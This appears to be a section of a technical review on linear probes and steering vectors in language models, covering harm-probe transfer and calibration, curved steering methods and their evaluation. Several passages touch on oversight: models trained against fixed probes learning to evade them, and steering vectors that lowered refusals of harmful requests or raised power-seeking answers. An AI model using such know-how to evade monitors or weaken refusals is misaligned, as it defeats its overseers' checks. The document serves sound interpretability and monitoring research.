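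### Harm probes on new models and new prompts

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Marios Tsatsos, October 2026) tests whether a developer who replaces a model can keep using its probes. Tsatsos trained harm probes on four base models with 450 prompts from XSTest, which uses the same alarming words in harmless and harmful prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". He then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat version of the base model and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by training the base model on outputs from DeepSeek-R1.

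The direction from harmless to harmful prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between the base models and their successors, but the probes still ranked the prompts about as well. On held-out types of XSTest prompt, AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027. If the two classes are spherical clouds of equal size, rotating the direction by θ leaves cos θ of their separation along the original direction. At 35 degrees this is 82 percent, which would lower an AUC of 0.90 only to 0.85. The probes kept 88 to 98 percent of the separation on the reasoning models, so part of the rotation was probably in directions that the probes ignore.

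The thresholds worked much less well when the prompts changed. Tsatsos set a threshold at which the probes flagged 90 percent of the harmful prompts in XSTest. At the same threshold, they flagged only 19 to 34 percent of toxic prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59 to 81 percent of the toxic prompts and at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions. But they also flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and 38 to 68 percent when applied to the reasoning models.

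Uneven spacing between scores can't explain these false alarms, because it doesn't change which prompts score higher and so can't lower the AUC. AUC fell from 0.88–0.93 on XSTest to 0.67–0.84 on OR-Bench, so many harmless prompts scored higher than toxic ones. A better threshold wouldn't solve this. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that catches 90 percent of the toxic prompts would also flag 45 to 75 percent of the harmless ones.

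A folded scale could also put prompts in the wrong order, but alarming vocabulary is a simpler explanation. A classifier that saw only the text had an AUC of 0.64 on the same prompts, close to the weakest probe's 0.67. (OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process, so some of the apparent errors may be wrong labels.)

A threshold can also miss its intended rate in less extreme cases. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term calibration transfer for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false-alarm rate when harmless traffic changes. In one test of monitors for AI agents, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) set a threshold for at most 10 percent false alarms and got 18.7 percent on the test data, a gap that chance would produce less than once in 500 tries. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set a threshold to make a probe active on 10 percent of tokens in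 general text, but the probe was active on 3.8 percent of tokens in answers with many numbers and 12.7 percent in chat instructions.

A probe can also fail if the model is trained against it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probe scores as a training signal and found that models quickly learned to evade fixed probes while keeping the unwanted behaviour. Updating the probes during training solved much of the problem, and linear probes then worked about as well as nonlinear ones with 16 boundaries.

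A linear probe can fail because its boundary is flat or because its training data was too narrow. Training a single linear probe on the old examples together with examples like those it got wrong helps distinguish these causes. If the retrained probe handles both kinds of example, broader data was enough, whatever the underlying shape. Ying and colleagues found this for truth and lying, where one probe trained on all their datasets did about as well as the best specialised probes. If the retrained probe still fails but a nonlinear probe trained on the same mixture succeeds on new examples, the flat boundary is the more likely cause.

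### Checking and recalibrating a probe

Before using a probe's score as a measurement, a developer should plot it against known levels for examples not used in training. The plot should show both individual scores and the average at each level. If the model represents the levels along a half-circle, the averages form an S-shape, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. If the averages rise and then fall, the score does not preserve the order of the levels. If the individual scores form two groups and only the share of examples in each group changes with the level, the model may not represent the quantity on a graded scale.

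The next step is to measure the average and spread of the probe's error at each level, and the AUC between neighbouring levels, because an overall R² or AUC can hide a failure at the severe end. A large error at one level may come from noisy labels rather than from the probe. Lutterbach and colleagues found that local R² was up to 0.22 lower for the dimmest third of galaxies than for the brightest third, mostly because the dim galaxies' labels were noisier. For harmfulness, the equivalent check is to compare the probe's error with how much human raters disagree at that level. The test should also include harmless prompts with alarming words, and a text-only classifier for comparison.

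If a probe's scores are in the right order but wrongly spaced, a monotone curve can correct the spacing. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing step curve that best fits the labelled examples. On the half-circle, it would map scores of 0.24, 0.95 and 2.06 to levels 1, 2 and 3. Isotonic regression can't restore lost precision, so the noisy probe would still separate level 0 from level 1 poorly. It also can't repair the order, and on the three-quarter circle it would assign 8.5 to each of levels 7, 8, 9 and 10. A long flat stretch in the fitted curve is therefore a warning that the scores may be out of order.

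A developer who uses a probe as an alarm may find the false-alarm rate more useful than the level of the quantity. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) fits an isotonic curve to the scores of harmless examples only, which gives the expected false-alarm rate at every threshold. This suits security work, where attacks change quickly and harmless traffic is comparatively stable. The developer has to repeat the fit whenever the harmless traffic or the model changes.

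The number of harmless examples limits how strict a false-alarm guarantee can be. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives a minimum of 59 examples for a 5 percent false-alarm limit and 29 for a 10 percent limit. If the true false-alarm rate at some threshold were 5 percent, the chance that all 59 examples would score below that threshold would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. The same calculation accounts for the minimum of 29.

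A nonlinear probe is worth trying only after that. The comparison with the linear probe should hold out whole levels, as in the earlier test of a line against a spline. Holding out some middle levels tests interpolation, and holding out the highest levels tests extrapolation. The nonlinear probe is justified if it clearly beats a recalibrated linear one on the held-out levels, with the same training data and over several random splits.

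A fitted curve won't necessarily extrapolate any better, because many different curves fit levels 0 to 5 of the half-circle almost perfectly but disagree about level 10. Collecting labelled examples of the severe levels would fix this. Until then, the developer should treat a score near the top of the training range as a lower limit on severity and send the case for review.

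## Changing a graded quantity with a steering vector

Curvature is a bigger problem for steering than for reading. A probe only scores activations the model has produced, whereas a steering vector creates new ones, which may be unlike any the model produces on its own. But steering vectors also fail for reasons unrelated to curvature, and few published comparisons separate those failures from the ones curvature causes.

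### Halfway across a half-circle

The toy half-circle has level 0 at (1, 0), level 5 at (0, 1) and level 10 at (−1, 0), so the difference-of-means vector from 0 to 10 is (−2, 0). Adding all of it at level 0 gives the activation for level 10. Adding half of it to try to reach level 5 gives (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which is no closer to level 5 than to any other level. The end-to-end probe from the previous section scores the centre at 5, so a developer who checked with that probe would think the steering had worked.

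Shorter steps do much less damage. The table gives distances from the midpoints of several straight paths, measured in radii. The correct level is 5 in each case.

| Ends of the path | Midpoint to level 5 | Midpoint to either end |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 3 and 7 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 1 and 9 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 0 and 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Doubling the length of a short step roughly quadruples the error. For the same reason, the error stays small on a scale that curves only slightly. If levels 0 to 10 covered only 36 degrees of the circle, the midpoint of a straight line from level 0 to level 10 would be just 0.05 radii off the circle.

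Short steps help only if the vector changes along the way. The vector from level 4 to level 5 is about (−0.31, 0.05). Adding it at level 0 gives (0.69, 0.05), which is still closer to level 0 than to level 1. Adding it ten times from level 0 gives (−2.09, 0.49), far beyond the end of the scale.

Whether leaving the curve causes problems depends on which coordinates later layers use. If they use only the horizontal coordinate, the centre works as well as level 5. Coherence did drop midway along straight paths between personas, and straight steering widened a model's belief distribution, but nobody seems to have run such a test for degrees of harm or dishonesty.

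### How Curveball steering works

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song et al., 2026) proposes a way to steer along a curved path without knowing the quantity's intermediate levels. The method needs only two contrasting classes of activations, such as those for power-seeking answers and those for other answers.

1. Subtract the overall average from the activations.
2. Run kernel PCA with the polynomial kernel k(u, v) = (u·v + γ)ᵖ, where p is 2 or 3. This amounts to adding products of coordinates, such as u₁² and u₁u₂, as extra coordinates and then running ordinary PCA. Each activation gets a short list of new coordinates.
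3. Average the new coordinates for each class, and scale the arrow between the two averages to length 1.
4. While the model writes, convert the last token's activation to the new coordinates and add α times this arrow.
5. Map the shifted coordinates back to an activation. Kernel PCA has no exact inverse, so this step uses an estimate based on the training activations.
6. Map the unshifted coordinates back as well, and subtract the result from the original activation. Add this remainder to the steered activation, so that steering keeps whatever the new coordinates leave out.

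With p = 1, the method reduces to steering in ordinary PCA space. When p is higher, a straight shift in the new coordinates generally becomes a curved path when mapped back, and the same α moves different activations by different amounts and in different directions.

The path may still not be the right curve. Take the half-circle and the kernel (u·v + 1)². In the expanded space, the squared distance from an activation (x, y) to the point halfway between levels 0 and 10 is

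(x² + y²)² + 2y² + 1.

This is 1 at the centre of the circle, 2 at both ends and 4 at level 5. Mapping the halfway point back to the nearest activation would therefore return the centre, as straight steering does. Subtracting the average first changes the distances, but the centre remains the nearest point. Curveball can follow the half-circle only if the choice of components or the approximate inverse pulls the result towards the training activations.

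Raval and colleagues tested Curveball on artificial data, with two classes on separate patches of a sphere in 512 dimensions. They varied the curvature and the steering strength, and in 72.9 percent of conditions Curveball brought points about as close to the target class as straight steering did, or closer. The methods performed similarly on gently curved spheres, but on strongly curved ones straight steering pushed points far off the surface. However, they raised the curvature by shrinking the sphere and kept the same range of strengths, so a given straight shift overshot the smaller spheres by more. Part of Curveball's advantage could come from this mismatch between steering strength and sphere size.

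### Results on two small models

The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini. The first four rows are for two-choice questions and show the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of the answer that matches the behaviour. The last four are for open-ended replies, which a language model scored for a trait on a scale of 0 to 100, and show the increase in that score.

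| Target | Llama, Curveball | Llama, straight | Phi, Curveball | Phi, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | **47** | 16 | **14.9** | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | **28** | 15 | **6.7** | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | **24** | 14 | **25.4** | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | **21** | **93.4** | 2.1 |
| Sadness | **19.5** | 15.4 | **100** | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | **41.4** | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | **54.9** | 75 | **85** |
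| Rudeness | 26.1 | **85.7** | **100** | 61 |

Curveball was ahead in ten of the sixteen comparisons and behind in five. Its lead was clearest on the two-choice questions. On open-ended replies from Llama, straight steering did better on three of the four traits, including rudeness, where it led by nearly 60 points.

The steering strengths of the two methods are hard to compare, because one unit in kernel coordinates is not one unit in activation space. On Phi, the straight vectors moved the two-choice answers by less than 3 points but raised the trait scores by 61 to 90. Straight steering can evidently change this model's behaviour a lot, so the vectors for the two-choice questions may have been too weak. The scores measure only the targeted behaviour, not whether the replies stayed coherent or other behaviours changed.

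How Curveball adjusts to each activation may matter more than its ability to follow a curve. Raval and colleagues measured whether the method moved an activation further when its counterpart in the other class was further away. The rank correlations were 0.38 to 0.54 for self-awareness, power-seeking and wealth-seeking, where Curveball did better on Llama, and −0.42 for corrigibility, where it did worse. For the four traits, the correlations were between 0 and 0.14. Raval and colleagues suggest using this correlation to choose between the methods.

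Steering along a straight direction can also have adjustable strength. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, analysed an edit that GPT-6 Astra had made to a small Qwen model to improve its mathematics. The edit in effect pushes the activation along one fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on that activation. Training the rule that sets the strength, while keeping the direction fixed, improved the results further. A comparison meant to show the value of curvature should therefore let the straight method vary its strength as well.

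### What the distance ratio measures

Raval and colleagues motivate Curveball with a distance ratio that they interpret as evidence of curvature. They trained several variational autoencoders, networks that compress an activation into a short code z and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction consists of a mean μ(z) and a spread σ(z) for every coordinate. The length of a small step in code space comes from the matrix

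g = JμᵀJμ + JσᵀJσ

where Jμ and Jσ contain the slopes of the mean and the spread with respect to the code. They found the shortest path between two codes under this measure and divided its length by the straight-line distance between the codes. For many of the 500 random pairs per concept, the ratio was well above 1, and its distribution differed between concepts.

Scaling alone can produce such a ratio, because the numerator is in units of activation space and the denominator is in units of code space. If the mean is μ(z) = 5z, the surface is flat and the ratio is 5. If a flat surface stretches one code direction by a factor of 5 and another by a factor of 2, the ratios range from 2 to 5. Differences in the ratio between concepts could therefore come from how widely their activations are spread.

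Uncertainty can also raise the ratio. Suppose the mean preserves every length exactly, so the first term alone gives a ratio of 1, and each of 2,048 spreads changes by 0.02 per unit of code. The second term then adds 2,048 × 0.02² ≈ 0.82 to the squared ratio, which raises the ratio to √1.82 ≈ 1.35. Averaging over several autoencoders adds further length where their outputs differ, which is most likely where data is scarce. Raval and colleagues intended this effect because it keeps paths within well-sampled regions, but it makes the ratio unsuitable as a measure of bending.

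A better ratio would use only the mean term and divide the path length by the straight-line distance between the two reconstructed activations. Both lengths would then have the same units, and a flat surface would give a ratio of 1 at any scale. Running the procedure on artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the real ones would also show how large a ratio to expect without curvature.

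### Changes of angle and length

Adding a vector to an activation changes its direction and length. The same vector turns different activations by different amounts. For example, a vector of length 10 added at a right angle turns an activation of length 10 by 45 degrees, but an activation of length 20 by only about 27 degrees. A steering vector could therefore have inconsistent effects across tokens even if the model represented the concept along a straight line.

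Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They tested truthfulness, toxicity and two sentiment datasets. Linear probes did almost as well when every activation had the same length, while probes that used only an activation's length stayed near chance. This is compatible with the idea that a feature's intensity scales its vector, because that idea concerns the length of one feature's vector within the activation rather than the length of the whole activation.

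They then compared two methods that turn each activation to the same angle with the steering direction. Spherical steering rotates the activation and keeps its length fixed. Matched addition adds enough of the steering vector to reach that angle and lets the activation grow longer. If an activation starts at a right angle to the steering direction, adding enough of the vector to reach a cosine of 0.7 makes it 40 percent longer. At strong settings, rotation harmed the model's ability to predict ordinary text and its score on a general-knowledge test much more than addition did.

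Making the rotated activations 1.2 times as long reduced this damage. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell by a factor of about 1.8 at the strongest setting, while scores on the targeted behaviour changed by at most about 2.5 points. The largest factor tested, 1.2, was the best in every case at that setting, so longer activations might do better still.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for information besides the steered concept. But each block in these models normalises its input, so the next block receives the same input at either length. The extra length can help only by making later blocks' additions to the residual stream relatively small. When every token received the same added vector, restoring the original length made little difference.

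Length and curvature are easy to confuse because a straight path between two equally long activations always passes through shorter ones. On the half-circle, the midpoint between levels 2 and 8 is (0, 0.59), and stretching it to length 1 gives (0, 1), which is level 5. A study that finds damage in the middle of a straight path should repeat the test with the length corrected, because if the damage remains, the angle is also wrong.

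### Sensitive directions

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, attribute steering failures to a small part of the steering vector that has large and erratic effects. Their loss is −log p, where p is the steered model's probability for a token that signals the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. They compute the second derivatives of this loss with respect to the steering vector, averaged over 12 prompts. Along the directions with the largest second derivatives, which they call sharp, the slope of the loss changes fastest. This curvature is in the model's response, and it can occur even when the concept's values lie on a straight line.

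Azizi and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal, at three layers each. They steered with only the part of the steering vector that lies in the 15 sharpest directions. In all 36 conditions, the undesired token was more probable than the desired one on most inputs (53 to 100 percent). They describe this as reversing the behaviour, but random directions gave rates of 60 to 86 percent in most conditions, so a rate above 50 percent is not evidence of reversal. The rate exceeded 86 percent in 17 conditions, which is stronger evidence, particularly for refusal in Llama, where it was 100 percent at every layer.

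Their results for the opposite operation, subtracting the sharp part from an ordinary steering vector, are more convincing. The cleaned vector did better than the ordinary one on open-ended text in all 25 conditions. In Qwen2.5 7B, the unsteered model refused 78 percent of harmful requests. The ordinary vector, which should have increased refusals, reduced them to 36–44 percent, depending on the layer, while the cleaned vector raised them to 88–98 percent.

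The sharp part made up 1 to 5 percent of the vector's squared length, so it was 10 to 22 percent as long as the vector. Where the ordinary vector had lowered refusals, cleaning it worked better than reversing its sign, by 23 to 38 points. The sharp directions barely overlapped with the leading principal components, so a PCA plot wouldn't reveal them.

Because a cleaned vector is still straight, these gains suggest that a faulty direction caused many of the failures, and they are not evidence for steering along a curve. Each original vector came from only 20 pairs of examples, so part of the sharp component may be sampling noise that more pairs would have removed.

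### Overlapping concepts

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats every concept as having a straight direction, but the directions overlap. Overlap is unavoidable when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, and it makes the cause of a change ambiguous. Suppose three concepts in a plane have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). A difference of (1, 1) between two activations could come from equal amounts of the first two concepts or from the third alone.

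Gao and colleagues imagine a cylinder around each prompt's activation. Its axis is the difference between the prompt's activation with and without an instruction to express the concept. A general steering vector, averaged over many prompts, usually points partly along this axis and partly perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part can strengthen the target concept or favour other concepts, depending on which sector of the cylinder it falls in. They argue that nobody can work out the favourable sector from the axis and the steering vector alone, so the outcome for a single prompt is unpredictable.

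They tested this account on 100 concepts, mainly in Gemma 2B and LLaMA-2 7B. When they shrank the sideways part of the steering vector, the concept appeared only at higher strengths, but the text also stayed coherent at higher strengths. This fits the cylinder, but it would also fit a simpler explanation: shrinking the sideways part makes the whole vector shorter. They could have ruled this out by restoring the vector's original length.

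In another test, they compared pairs of prompts. If the axis determined the outcome, prompts with similar axes should need similar steering strengths before the concept appears. The correlation between the similarity of the axes and the difference in strength was only −0.034. This is evidence against predicting success from the axis alone, but it doesn't show that overlapping concepts are the cause. Prompts with similar axes could differ in the length of their activations, in how close they already were to expressing the concept, or in where they lie on a curve.

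### Learned curved paths

Flow steering replaces the vector with a network that computes each move from the current activation. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a network that takes the activation and a description of a concept, and computes a small step. The new activation goes back into the network for the next step, and after three steps the result continues through the language model. They trained the network on up to about 16,000 concepts, using only texts that express each concept.

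They evaluated it on AxBench, which rates each reply on how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The reply's score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of these three ratings. The table also includes HyperSteer, another learned method, which computes a single vector from the description.

| Method | Concepts tested | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
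| Difference of means | Same as in training | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| HyperSteer | New | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| Prompting | New | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| Flow, one step | New | 0.837 | not tested |
| Flow, three steps | New | 1.015 | 1.113 |

Flow steering clearly beat prompting on the smaller model but led by only 0.022 on the larger one. A lead that small could be chance, since the 95 percent interval for the smaller model's score extended about 0.05 in each direction.

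Jin and colleagues conclude that effective steering needs curved paths that take several steps and vary between tokens. In a ten-step version, the early steps had cosine similarities below 0.25 with the late ones, so the paths bend. The total shifts at different tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.29, so their directions also varied between tokens.

Only the last activation on the path continues to the language model's next layer, so a single straight shift to the same place would have had an identical effect. The bend therefore doesn't show that the concept's values lie on a curve. Extra steps also give the network more computation for choosing where the path ends. A single step brought most of the improvement over a difference of means, so learning the shift and adapting it to each token account for much of the gain.

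Other results suggest that the best kind of intervention depends on the concept. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) trained small adjustments to a model's attention blocks. These adjustments change the activations differently for different texts. The average change agreed well with the ordinary steering vector for some concepts and poorly for others. They warn that poor agreement doesn't rule out some other fixed direction.

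### One vector for four behaviours

Hewitt tested the linear representation hypothesis more directly in two experiments from November 2026. In the first, Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, one of which is writing replies with a negative sentiment. Which task the model performs depends only on how strongly Hewitt adds the vector. In the second, two vectors each steer the model well towards their own task, but their sum steers it towards an unrelated third task.

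The first experiment contradicts intensity as scaling, which predicts that a longer vector will produce more of the same behaviour. The second contradicts composition as addition, which predicts that the sum of the vectors will produce both behaviours together. Neither result requires a curved manifold. For example, later layers could compute a score from the activation and trigger one behaviour when the score is between 1 and 2, and another when it is between 2 and 3. Ordinary networks can compute such rules, and lengthening a single vector that raises the score would trigger the behaviours one after the other.

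Hewitt found these vectors by using gradient descent to search thousands of dimensions for this result. The experiments therefore prove that such vectors exist, but they don't show how common these vectors are among the directions a model uses for ordinary text. If a vector doesn't correspond to a feature of the model, the hypothesis implies nothing about its length.

Hewitt replies that difference-of-means vectors are no more natural than trained ones. An average of activations in a high-dimensional space is also an odd object, and trained vectors often steer better with fewer side effects. Anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. Without such a definition, developers can't use the hypothesis to predict which vectors will behave linearly.

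Some evidence favours the linear view for vectors taken from ordinary contrasts. For example, stated confidence rose unevenly but never fell as Miao and Ungar strengthened their confidence vector. A stronger test would use texts that express a concept to increasing degrees. If the activations for these texts moved along Hewitt's vector from one task's region into the next, the effect would occur in ordinary use. Testing difference-of-means vectors over a wide range of strengths would also show how often a second behaviour appears.

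Either way, a developer who trains a steering vector and finds that it works at one strength has little evidence that it will work at a higher strength. Two vectors that are safe separately may also be unsafe when used together.

### Choosing a method

Before choosing a curved method, a developer should collect activations for several intermediate levels and compare the straight path's distance from the curve with the ordinary scatter of activations around the curve. Suppose activations typically lie within 0.1 radii of the half-circle. A straight step across almost three levels stays within that distance of the curve, but a straight path from end to end gets ten times as far away. A curved method adds little for steps that stay within the scatter.

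The evaluation should then cover intermediate targets, because a method can succeed at the endpoint but do poorly at the levels before it. For example, *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* tests a method that learns distances from the model's outputs. On four tasks about weekdays, months, letters and ages, this method reached the target more reliably than the straight path or the spline. Its intermediate outputs were more natural than theirs for weekdays and months, but less natural for letters and ages. At each intermediate level, the steered outputs should resemble outputs from prompts that naturally have that level, in both their average and their variety.

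A setting such as α = 5 doesn't mean the same thing in two steering methods, so a comparison should match how far each method moves the activation or, as Sadeghi and Becker did, how much it disturbs unrelated text. For a fair comparison, the straight method should also have a cleaned vector, a corrected length and a strength that adapts to each activation. If a curved method still performs better, curvature is a more likely reason.

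Steering vectors often degrade a model's general performance, so *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024) recommends testing for side effects with small versions of standard benchmarks and perplexity on good text. These checks are not enough for safety, because steering can also change behaviours they don't measure. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) applied five linear methods to three models and measured the results on 17 datasets. Reasoning scores hardly changed, but social behaviours such as sycophancy often got worse. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering the model away from answers that contradict their source text made it comply with some harmful requests and become much more biased, even though the intervention was designed to limit side effects.

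The tests should also measure what the model does rather than what it reports about itself. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) steered four models at the same strength when they filled in questionnaires about risk and when they performed risky tasks. Largely separate directions controlled their answers and their behavior. A vector that makes a model choose the cautious answer in a questionnaire may therefore leave its decisions as risky as before.
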